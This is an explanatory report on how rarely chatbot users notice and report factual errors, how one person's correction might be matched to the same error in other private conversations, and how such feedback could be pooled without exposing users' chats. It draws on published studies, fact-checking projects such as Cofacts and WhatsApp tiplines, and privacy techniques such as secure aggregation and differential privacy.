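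People who are asked to look for errors also miss most of them. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had twenty annotators check 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, section by section. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-32B, wrote 401 of the answers, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 under a prompt designed to introduce a factual error. Where the annotators disagreed with one another or with an automated check by GPT-5, medical experts and online workers who had passed a fact-checking test decided whether the section contained an error. A typical annotator had marked only 20–21% of the errors that these adjudicators confirmed.

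AI researchers caught 35–37% of the errors, students training for medical professions 22–23%, and medical professionals 11–12%. The professionals may have relied on what they already knew, since they didn't have to find at least one source for each answer, as the other two groups did. The groups read different selections of answers, though, so the comparison is rough.

The annotators weren't patients with a personal interest in the answers, and the adjudicators counted minor errors as well as serious ones. They also saw comments from the annotators and GPT-5, which may have led them to count borderline cases as errors. But most errors that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 spotted never reached an adjudicator, so the annotators may have missed even more than the reported figures.

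Annotators also rated each answer as a whole. For short answers with an error in every section, the most common rating was "fully accurate". A thumbs-up also rates the whole answer, so a user can easily give one to an answer that gives sound general advice but includes a wrong dose.

### Why wrong answers escape notice

Some of the statistics learners checked the chatbot only when it contradicted what they already believed. This works badly for beginners, who may have no relevant beliefs or mistaken ones. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an information-search experiment. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more gave fewer correct answers, as did those who rated their own familiarity higher.

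Knowing a subject helps people notice AI errors in it. In a maths-tutoring experiment, *When LLMs Hallucinate*, learners who scored higher on a pre-test were better at recognising incorrect feedback from the AI. The computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly described catching errors in coding and other technical subjects. People can't describe errors they never noticed, so these accounts can't show how many the students missed in other subjects.

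People may even scrutinize wrong answers less than right ones. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants asked a follow-up question 29% of the time when the AI was wrong and 34% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, they also spent about eight seconds less on each question and felt more confident in their answers. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers may have matched participants' intuitions, which would mean that people are least likely to question the errors they are most likely to believe.

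Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily teach people to notice its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned to rely less on an unreliable model when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without those answers, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them as often as one that had been right four times in a row. Someone who doesn't check a chatbot's answers is in much the same position, and could use it for months without discovering which subjects it gets wrong.

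### When users prefer the wrong answer

Users sometimes choose the least accurate of several answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI to behave and then talked to language models. The most common request was truthfulness, made by 49% of participants. The researchers fact-checked a random sample of 50 conversations. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, but 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

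Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers and invented book titles attributed to real authors. The researchers allowed themselves up to 30 minutes to check each claim, which few users would spend on a casual question. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and considered the correct answers propaganda. If both had given a thumbs-down, only the expert's would have been justified, but the company would have received the same signal from each.

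Twelve responses are too few to give a reliable error rate, even for the 21 models that PRISM's participants used in late 2023. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) examined a larger sample of 800 answers from conversations held between April and August 2023. It found errors in 251 of them (31.4%), but only 157 (about 20% of the 800) conflicted with facts. Most of the others failed to address what the user had asked.

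These rates are now out of date. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, and flagged factual errors in five (0.1%). This figure, too, includes only the errors people noticed. If the tutors had missed four errors in five, as the medical annotators did, the true rate would be about 0.7%. The tutors probably missed fewer, because the messages were short and they knew the subject.

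### From noticing to reporting

Very few people use the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed how 372 Google developers used an internal AI coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of their approximately 36,000 exchanges with the assistant (0.6%), and these ratings came from only 2% of conversations.

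The researchers then looked for implicit feedback, meaning signs of satisfaction or frustration in what a developer wrote next. An AI model found such signs in about 8% of exchanges, more than 13 times as many as had ratings, and most were negative. The model's classification matched that of two of the researchers 75% of the time on a sample they labelled by hand. The researchers warn that this measures how people feel about an answer, and a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

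Figures for general chatbots are also low, though they measure different things. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier research in which 1–3% of users gave feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the WildFeedback dataset, whose creators found written feedback in about 39,000 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or nearly 4%. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong".

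With a broader definition, feedback is far more common. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the messages that users sent later in a conversation. Most of it was negative, but the count included rephrased requests and requests for missing details, such as asking the chatbot to label an axis on a graph. A company looking for reports of false claims would have to separate them from these other complaints. When GPT-4o-mini was used to find feedback, it detected only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

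Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when they are dissatisfied with a chatbot's response. Many rephrase the request, start a new conversation, try another chatbot or fix the answer themselves. Some found it hard to explain what was wrong. The five inexperienced users often gave up, and several hadn't known they could give feedback.

Someone who has already found the right answer also has little to gain from reporting the wrong one. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-down usually can't tell whether anyone will read the report, whereas a reader who corrects a sentence on Wikipedia can see the result immediately. Yet written feedback can help a model repair its answer, according to *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026).

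### A million answers

Users may notice and report only a small share of errors. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 5% are wrong. If users notice a fifth of the 50,000 wrong answers, as the medical annotators did, and report 5% of the 10,000 they notice, the company receives 500 justified reports, or one for every hundred wrong answers.

Some users also report correct answers. If they do this for 0.1% of the 950,000 correct answers, the company gets another 950 reports, and only about a third of all its reports are right:

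$$\frac{500}{500+950} \approx 34\%$$

The 5% reporting rate is a guess, because the studies of whether people notice errors gave them a reason to report, and the studies of ratings didn't check which answers were wrong. The 0.1% rate for correct answers has somewhat more support. By a rough calculation from Cecil and Freedman's figures, annotators marked about 2% of correct sections as wrong. If users wrongly doubted 2% of correct answers and reported 5% of those, they would report 0.1% of correct answers. The total of 1,450 reports is about 0.15% of all answers, which is plausible given that Google's developers rated 0.6% of exchanges and their ratings included praise and complaints unrelated to facts.

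Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| | Justified reports | Mistaken reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 500 | 950 | 34% |
| Users notice 40% of errors instead of 20% | 1,000 | 950 | 51% |
| Users are twice as likely to report any answer they think is wrong | 1,000 | 1,900 | 34% |
| Only 1% of answers are wrong | 100 | 990 | 9% |

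A more convenient button would bring in more reports, both correct and mistaken, so the company would learn of more errors but would have just as much trouble telling which reports were right. Helping users recognise errors would make their reports more accurate. As models improve, a smaller share of reports will be correct unless users also get better at judging answers. Deliberately false reports would reduce that share further.

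### Which errors stay hidden

Errors vary widely around the averages in this calculation. Suppose a chatbot repeats the same false claim in 10,000 answers. If users notice it a fifth of the time and report 5% of what they notice, the company gets about 100 reports. A correct claim that appears equally often would get about 10, so someone who could group the reports by claim would have a good reason to investigate the false one.

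But if the error is subtle and only 1% of users notice it, the company gets about five reports. If 5% of users reject a correct answer about vaccines and are just as likely to report it, that answer gets about 25. A company that prioritized answers by number of reports would therefore investigate the correct answer before the false one, and someone would still have to check whether each was true.

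Rare errors can go unreported. If each appearance of an error has a 1% chance of leading to a report, a false claim that appears in 100 answers has a 37% chance of never being reported (0.99¹⁰⁰), and an invented detail that appears in only one conversation has a 99% chance.

Which errors get reported also depends on who is using the chatbot. In the statistics experiment, non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. A company that relied on reports might therefore hear a lot about faulty code from experienced programmers and very little about wrong visa advice given to recent immigrants. The errors lowered scores most among women and people who knew less about statistics, so the number of reports from a group may be a poor guide to how much errors harm it.

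Surveys also miss errors that users don't notice. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 68% of users said they had encountered made-up answers, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. Some of the 18% may have received only accurate answers or asked only for help with wording, and others may have believed made-up answers.

### Designs that might raise reporting

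Warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes seem to have little effect, and a warning attached to every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people deal with AI errors. In one, the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

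More specific help seems to work better. In another experiment in the review, people detected more errors after reading descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. People also relied less on wrong answers when the answers included links to sources or visible inconsistencies, probably because these made checking easier. Explanations without sources could make people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Blanchard and colleagues caution that most of these experiments measured whether people followed the AI's advice, and few measured whether they had become suspicious or checked it. A person can ignore bad advice without identifying the error, and would then have nothing specific to report.

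Shorter answers may also help people notice errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners using a less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors involving faulty logic, although they didn't consult other resources more often. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant doubt has the same weakness as a general warning, and a chatbot that expressed doubt only when it was likely to be wrong would be more useful.

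Other designs make it easier to describe a problem. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, which lets users highlight a passage and comment on it, and can ask them questions to make a vague complaint specific. Twenty people completed one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and more useful feedback with FeedbackGPT. The tasks drew on the participants' own experiences, so they knew things the model didn't. Someone asking about an unfamiliar illness lacks that advantage, and a highlighting tool won't show them which sentence is false. But people who do spot an error could use highlighting to show the company which claim they dispute, which they can't do with a thumbs-down on a long answer.

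Companies could also ask for feedback more often, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites research suggesting that frequent requests can make users less satisfied. A chatbot could limit interruptions by asking only when the user's next message suggests a problem. For example, if someone writes "that can't be right", it could ask which statement they doubt and whether they have a source. This would turn some implicit feedback into usable reports, but it wouldn't reach people who are happy with a wrong answer.

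Those people might be able to report errors later. A tenant may learn the correct notice period from a lawyer a week after asking the chatbot, and a pharmacist may tell a patient that the chatbot's advice about a drug was wrong. A short follow-up question, sent only to people who had agreed to receive one, could pick up errors they couldn't have noticed during the conversation. It would work best when the user's original question had a clear outcome, and many users would probably ignore it.

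A company could have reviewers check a random sample of answers instead of relying on users to notice errors. If 5% of answers were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 errors, and reviewers as good as the medical annotators would catch about ten. Under the original assumptions, users' reports would reveal one error per 2,000 answers. A random sample would also cover subjects on which users rarely report errors, but reviewers would have to read conversations that users had not chosen to share.

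## Can one person's correction reach others given the same wrong answer?

Services that check forwarded messages already reuse one person's correction for others. Chats on apps such as LINE and WhatsApp are private, but the same rumour often passes through thousands of them, so one reply can be reused for everyone who receives the rumour. Corrections to chatbot answers are harder to reuse because software first has to recognise the same error in different words.

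### How people check private messages

Cofacts is a volunteer project in Taiwan, where most people use the messaging app LINE. Someone who receives a dubious message forwards it to the Cofacts chatbot, which searches a public database for similar ones. If volunteers have already answered the message, the chatbot sends their reply immediately. Otherwise the user can submit it, and Cofacts sends a reply through LINE once a volunteer has written one.

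The idea came from MyGoPen, another fact-checking account on LINE, whose administrators were individually answering many messages, most of them duplicates, according to IJNet's *Taiwanese Cofacts fact-checks information on LINE*. Storing the replies lets a few people answer many others. Around 2019, Cofacts received over 20,000 inquiries a month and had only 10 to 20 active editors a week, according to Cofacts' *Accelerating crowd-sourced fact-checking chatbot system*. But new rumours still need new replies, and 6,000 reported messages in the five months before Taiwan's 2018 election overwhelmed the volunteers.

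Anyone can register with Cofacts to write replies and vote on other people's, and it doesn't vet their expertise (Chen, 2026, *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management*). If volunteers disagree, the user may get several replies and have to weigh them.

On WhatsApp, people can forward suspicious messages to a tipline, a phone number that fact-checkers run. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. Fact-checkers therefore depend on recipients to show them what is circulating in private chats.

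### Overlap, speed and coverage

Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, compared Cofacts with two professional sites, MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center. They used software to pair fact checks that covered the same claim and appeared within 45 days of each other. The pairs included 46.4% of the professional articles but only 2.4% of the crowd's fact checks, so the software found no professional counterpart for most of what people asked Cofacts about.

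When no professional article existed at the time of the first request, Cofacts answered before the professionals in 754 of 879 cases (86%). This comparison leaves out another 897 cases where professionals were quickest, with an article already online when someone asked Cofacts. In 454 of these, the volunteers just linked to that article. Volunteers took a median of 17 minutes to reply when a professional fact check already existed, and about 12 hours longer when professionals never covered the claim. Some of that gap may exist because professionals avoid the hardest questions.

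The volunteers' verdicts matched the professionals' in 98.8% of 321 cases. But the professionals had called 309 of those claims false, so a volunteer who called everything false would have matched them 96% of the time. In one of the four disagreements, about a haze warning, both sides were right but had answered at different times.

*Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) compared submissions to a WhatsApp tipline from India's 2019 general election with messages in more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics. Of the items shared over 100 times in those groups, 67% of images and 23% of text messages had also reached the tipline. Only 10% of the popular text messages matched published fact checks.

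Among the most-shared tenth of images, about 80% reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups. Overall, 38.9% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after someone had sent the item to the tipline, so an instant reply could have influenced at most those shares. The researchers had no data on the fact-checkers' replies, so they couldn't measure how many shares those replies prevented.

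People often sent in the same messages. In the groups of similar messages that contained checkable claims, 7,068 of 9,604 submissions (74%) were exact copies of others. One piece of false advice, about what voters should do if their name was missing from the electoral roll, was sent in 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages. The researchers only examined groups with at least five different versions, so these figures leave out rumours that few people sent in.

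### How claim matching works

To match claims in chatbot answers, software first splits each answer into separate claims and rewrites them so that they make sense on their own. "No, that's optional" is useless without the subject, place and date. A language model then converts each claim into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

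$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The similarity equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is lower otherwise. The software treats two claims as the same if it exceeds a threshold.

Kazemi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9. A journalist read three messages from each of 559 groups that the software had formed, and in 98% of the groups all three contained the same claim. This shows that the software made few false matches, but not how many true matches it missed.

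Evidence from chatbots comes from semantic caches, which save money by reusing a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. In tests on pairs of questions from the website Quora, *TweakLLM* (2025) found that about 10% of matches were wrong at a similarity threshold of 0.70. At 0.97, 3% were wrong, but the software found only about a fifth of the true matches. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, report that a loose threshold produced wrong answers to 11–34% of requests, although a human check suggested that errors in the test data had inflated these rates. Their example is "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription", which look very similar but need different answers.

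False matches become a bigger problem when software searches all of a chatbot's answers for one claim. Suppose 1,000 of a million answers repeat a falsehood that someone has corrected, and the software finds 900 of them but also wrongly matches one in a thousand of the other answers. That adds 999 false matches, so more than half of the corrections would go to people whose answers didn't contain the error. A missed match leaves a user no worse off, but a false one may persuade someone to abandon a correct answer.

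### A correction that fits only one of two questions

Imagine that a city requires masks at polling stations in March but drops the rule before another election in November. A voter asks, "Do I have to wear a mask to vote in March?", and a chatbot wrongly says no. The voter reports the error, and raters approve a note saying that masks are compulsory. The chatbot later tells two other people that masks are optional. The similarity scores here are invented:

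| Later question | Similarity to the first question | Does the note apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Is a face covering compulsory at the polls this March? | 0.86 | Yes |
| Do I have to wear a mask to vote in November? | 0.95 | No |

At a threshold of 0.90, the system sends the note to the November voter, for whom it is false, but not to the March voter. At 0.85 both voters get it, and at 0.96 neither does. No threshold sends it only to the March voter. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the general point that an added condition can change the right answer while barely changing the similarity score.

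The system would work better if it stored the place and the election date with the note and checked them separately from the wording. If a question gave no date, the date of the conversation might be enough, but the chatbot might have to ask where the user lives. A note about a drug dose would need the patient's age or weight. Notes also need an expiry date or regular review, since rules change.

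A second model could check each proposed match before anyone saw the correction. Xin and Abouelseoud tested this approach in a cache and calculated that a perfect checker would let it answer an extra 20–28% of requests without increasing the error rate. An off-the-shelf model gained only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points on conversational questions, and did worse than no checker on search queries. Training the model on examples from the same source helped on three datasets, but made results worse on several years of customer-support messages because the mix of questions changed. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes a similar problem with thresholds, which can let through more errors than intended if nobody adjusts them as questions change. A company would need people to keep checking a sample of its matches.

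### Why forwarded messages are easier to match

People forward messages by copying them, so a simple text comparison finds most repeats. But a chatbot usually writes a new answer each time, and it may put the same false claim in the middle of a long explanation or spread it over two sentences.

Matching the questions instead of the answers doesn't solve this, because it would be hard to anticipate every wording for thousands of corrections. In January 2026, Google removed its AI-written summaries from some health searches after The Guardian reported that they gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for factors such as age and sex. Android Authority reported that the summaries disappeared for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" but still appeared for "lft reference range". Storyboard18 reported that checks several hours later found no summaries for any of the tested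 variants, so Google may have widened the block.

In longer conversations, a question's meaning can depend on earlier messages. For example, "Is that safe with alcohol?" could refer to any drug. Xin and Abouelseoud cite research by Atalar and colleagues that measured how often similarity scores ranked a case where a stored answer was acceptable above one where it was not. The scores did so 62–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on earlier judgments did so 75–89% of the time.

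Cofacts also tells volunteers that a request is valid only if people are forwarding the message, and that they may reject a request if only one person has reported the message. Unless the company first grouped them by claim, most chatbot answers would fail this test because their exact wording appears only once.

### Can earlier decisions replace new ratings?

Even with perfect matching, people have to judge a claim before anyone can reuse their verdict. On X, most notes never reach a verdict. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) proposes using past decisions to settle more of them.

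X's formula holds back notes with few ratings, even if nearly all of them are favourable. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed the main scoring model's other tests, and estimated that 34% would qualify if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

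The proposed rule summarises each note's ratings with eight numbers, four for each of the two camps that X's software infers. For each camp, the numbers measure support for the note, opposition to it, how many members have rated it, and how many of those raters hold views far from the centre. To be published, a new note must do at least as well on all eight numbers as five notes that X has already published, and no rejected note may do at least as well as the new one on all eight. The new note also needs support equivalent to about eight typical ratings, and it must still pass if the software adds one strongly negative rating to either camp.

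Laprevotte used notes written before 10 November 2025 as precedents and replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from the following ten months. The rule would have published 105,019 notes, compared with X's 91,670. Of these, 69,074 were the same notes, which the rule would have published a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The other 35,945 were notes X had not published, so using both systems would publish 39% more notes than X did alone.

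Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from people whom X had shown notes at random. Counting each rating equally, these raters found 85.8% of the added notes helpful, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. About a third of the notes added early no longer met the rule once all their ratings were in. The replay couldn't show how publishing a note would have changed its later ratings, and helpfulness is an imperfect measure of accuracy.

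Private chats would still need new ratings under this method. The added notes had a median of 50 ratings each, including 12 from the less represented camp, whereas a reported chatbot answer may have only one. The rule also ignores ratings from people without a record, and a new system would have no experienced raters or past decisions to compare with.

Laprevotte compares notes by their ratings, whatever their subject, so the precedents are "evidential rather than topical". For example, X could publish a note about the fake Ryanair picture because the note had stronger ratings than five notes about vaccines. Laprevotte suggests giving more weight in future to precedents on similar subjects, but each new note would still need its own ratings.

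Fact-checking private chats requires precedents about the claim itself. Once a panel has established that masks were compulsory in the March election, nobody has to research the question again for each voter who asks. Someone only has to decide whether the ruling applies to the new answer, which is much easier. If 15 people judged each of 100 differently worded versions from scratch, they would submit 1,500 ratings. If 15 people judged the first version and three checked whether the ruling applied to each of the other 99, the total would be 312. But a mistaken ruling would spread to all 100 versions, so users should be able to see the ruling and object to it.

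### Before, beside or after the answer

A company could use a ruling to change the chatbot's answer before anyone sees it, show a note beside the answer, or contact people who already received the wrong answer.

| Delivery | Who can benefit | What happens if the match is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | People who ask after the ruling | The chatbot may replace a correct answer without the user knowing |
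| Beside the answer | People who ask after the ruling and read the note | The user can compare the note with the answer and reject it |
| Later | People who received the error before the ruling | A message casts doubt on an answer that was right |

Correcting the answer before users see it is the most convenient option for them. The chatbot could look up the ruling and take it into account while writing. *TweakLLM* does something similar with cached answers, using a small model to adapt them to the new question. Rewriting answers this way could handle small differences between questions, but it may introduce new mistakes. Because users can't see the change, this approach needs the strictest matching.

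A note beside the answer is easier to challenge, but may not change the reader's mind. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a review of 30 studies in which fact-checking shifted political beliefs by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fact check would hold more accurate beliefs than about 61% of those who did not. People may accept a correction about a train timetable more readily than one about a politician they support.

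Notes on some answers can also create false confidence in answers without notes. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the others seem more accurate. If a chatbot displayed notes on 1% of its wrong answers, users might assume that it had checked the rest.

Many people will have received the wrong answer before there is a ruling on it. In the Indian tipline data, half of the submissions about a claim arrived within five hours on average, and 90% within 128 hours. If chatbot questions followed this pattern and notes took as long as they usually do on X, a note could reach more than half of the people asking only as a later message.

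People may welcome a later correction less from a chatbot than from a tipline. People who wrote to the Indian tipline wanted a fact check and often followed up if they hadn't received one. A chatbot user who believed the answer never asked for a check and may have forgotten the question. A notification could also reveal a health question to someone else looking at the phone, so putting the correction in the original chat and sending only a neutral alert would be safer. The company could reserve alerts for errors that might still cause harm, such as a wrong dose for a drug that someone takes every day.

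Corrections sometimes need correcting. Around 2019, Cofacts was planning to notify people who had looked up a message when volunteers updated the reply. To tell users that a correction had turned out to be wrong, an AI company would similarly have to record which conversations had received it, including those where the company had changed the answer before the user saw it.

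## What can be pooled from private conversations without exposing them?

Someone who presses thumbs-down because of one wrong sentence usually shares the whole conversation with the company. The conversation may contain a diagnosis, an address or a quarrel with a relative, none of which the company needs to count how many people disputed the sentence. Outside raters need more than a count, because they have to judge whether the sentence is false. How much a company can safely pool therefore depends on who will see it.

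### What a thumbs-down sends

OpenAI may train its models on an entire conversation if the user rates any response in it, even if that user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google and Anthropic have similar rules, which they set out in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

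| Chatbot | What the user shares by giving feedback | How long the company keeps it | May the company train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation | OpenAI's page gives no period | Yes, even after an opt-out |
| Gemini | The feedback, the last 24 hours of chats, and any uploads or data from connected apps in them | Up to three years | Yes, even if the user has stopped Google from saving chats |
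| Claude | The entire conversation, but not raw content from connected services | Up to five years | Yes |

The Gemini entry applies to people who have turned off Keep Activity, the setting that saves their chats. When it's on, Google already stores the chats and may train on them. Business customers also share conversations by rating answers. Anthropic doesn't train on their data by default, but it may do so once someone in the organisation rates an answer, unless the account's owner has turned off the rating buttons.

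Feedback can also outlast the conversation it came from. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted Claude chat from its storage within 30 days but keeps data from feedback for five years. Google and Anthropic separate feedback from the user's account, which protects the user's identity only if the conversation itself doesn't reveal it.

For people who never give feedback, the defaults matter more. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. Amazon's written policies didn't mention the practice, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Anthropic, which had previously asked users to opt in, announced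 its change in August 2025. Only Microsoft said it removed specific identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, before training.

OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. According to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it may also train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity, even if the user has turned training off.

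These rules may discourage useful reports. Pressing thumbs-down cancels a user's training opt-out for that conversation, so someone who opted out because they ask about their health has a good reason not to report a wrong answer about their medicine this way.

### Who else has read private chats

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already use human reviewers to read some of these conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows roughly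 where the person lives. Two users have since filed a proposed class action (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

Reviewers can sometimes work out who wrote a chat. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contractors for Meta said they routinely saw identifiable information, and reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received. The same paper describes how OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared by link, then withdrew the feature after a public backlash. Amazon also made shared chats available to search engines, with the user's name removed.

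The largest disclosure came through a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The New York Times and the other publishers suing the company wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. A judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations from people who had nothing to do with the case, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the court considered three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of stored chats, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the data. In March, the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

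For a time, the case also prevented OpenAI from deleting chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it fought that requirement and restored users' control. It also notes that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in a separate lawsuit. If a company stored disputed conversations for fact-checkers, a court could demand those too.

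### Removing names

The simplest protection is to delete names, addresses and other identifying details before anyone else reads a conversation, but deleting too much can make the conversation useless. In the copyright case, OpenAI first delivered the 20 million conversations with more than 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the result "unusable", according to a request for sanctions by the publishers, the News Plaintiffs (2026). OpenAI had argued that its logs may contain addresses or passwords and often run to more than 5,000 words, according to the technology news site The Decoder. At that length, the average of about 950 redactions per conversation would mean one every five words or so. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions about five weeks later.

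Removing too little is also easy. Constantin reports that OpenAI itself warns that its filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Even a conversation with no identifiers can reveal who someone is if it mentions, say, a rare illness, an unusual job and a small town.

### Minimum group sizes and summaries

A company can also withhold anything that only a few people have said. If it publishes a disputed claim only when at least 50 people have reported it, nobody can tell from the published claims what any one of them said. This protection fails if an attacker controls most of the reporting accounts. Someone who suspects that a colleague has reported an unusual claim could submit 49 reports of it from fake accounts and see whether the claim is published.

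Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude, combines minimum group sizes with summaries written by a language model. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes how it works. First, a model told to leave out personal details writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user wanted. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few chats or users, such as those with fewer than 50 chats. A model summarises each remaining group, and another grades the summaries from 1 to 5 on how well they protect privacy.

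Several layers of protection work better than one only if they don't all miss the same things. If a model that writes descriptions doesn't recognise a nickname as personal, a similar model that grades the summaries may not either. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, acknowledges this risk and also warns that a summary can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members. Anthropic audits the protections regularly, and outside researchers have developed stress tests such as *CanaryBench* (2026), which checks whether private details leak into such summaries.

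A bigger drawback for fact-checking is that summaries lose the detail that makes a claim true or false. From "Questions about normal ranges for liver tests", a fact-checker would know where to look but not which number the chatbot got wrong. A company could have the model extract the disputed claim instead of the user's request, but the grouping software would then have to separate similar claims that contradict each other. *Urania* (2025) introduced the first system of this type with a formal privacy guarantee. The system publishes only keywords that several conversations share. Keywords such as "paracetamol" and "dose" would reveal a cluster of complaints, but someone would still need to find out which dose was wrong.

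### Counting reports without reading them

With secure aggregation, a company can learn how many people reported a claim without learning who they were. Suppose Ana and Chloe dispute a claim and Ben doesn't, so their reports are 1, 1 and 0. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. The numbers are 40 for Ana and Ben, 17 for Ana and Chloe, and 63 for Ben and Chloe:

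- Ana sends 1 + 40 + 17 = 58.
- Ben sends 0 − 40 + 63 = 23.
- Chloe sends 1 − 17 − 63 = −79.

The secret numbers cancel out, leaving a total of 58 + 23 − 79 = 2. Real systems use much larger random numbers so that a single message reveals nothing. They also need a way to recover if somebody's phone disconnects halfway.

The method can add up reports of a claim only if the company has already listed that claim, so it can't discover new errors. It also doesn't let anyone read the evidence behind a report. It does little to protect conversations held on the company's own servers, because the company already has the text. It would be more useful for a chatbot that runs entirely on a phone, or for several AI companies that want to combine their counts for a claim without showing one another their own figures.

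A related idea is to train the model on the user's phone. The phone adjusts a copy of the model in response to the user's feedback and sends back only the adjustments, which the company averages with those from other phones. The largest models are too big for a phone, and the adjustments can reveal some of the text behind them unless the company adds protection. For fact-checking, the main problem is that nobody reads the disputed claim. Averaging the adjustments wouldn't separate justified reports from mistaken ones, which made up about two thirds of the total in the earlier example.

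### Differential privacy

Even an exact count can give someone away. If a published total rises from 12 to 13 on the day a particular employee files a report, their colleagues may guess what it was about. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that a published result barely depends on any one person's data. Formally, take two sets of reports, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them includes an extra person. A publishing method *M* satisfies the guarantee if, for every set *S* of possible results,

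$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.72.

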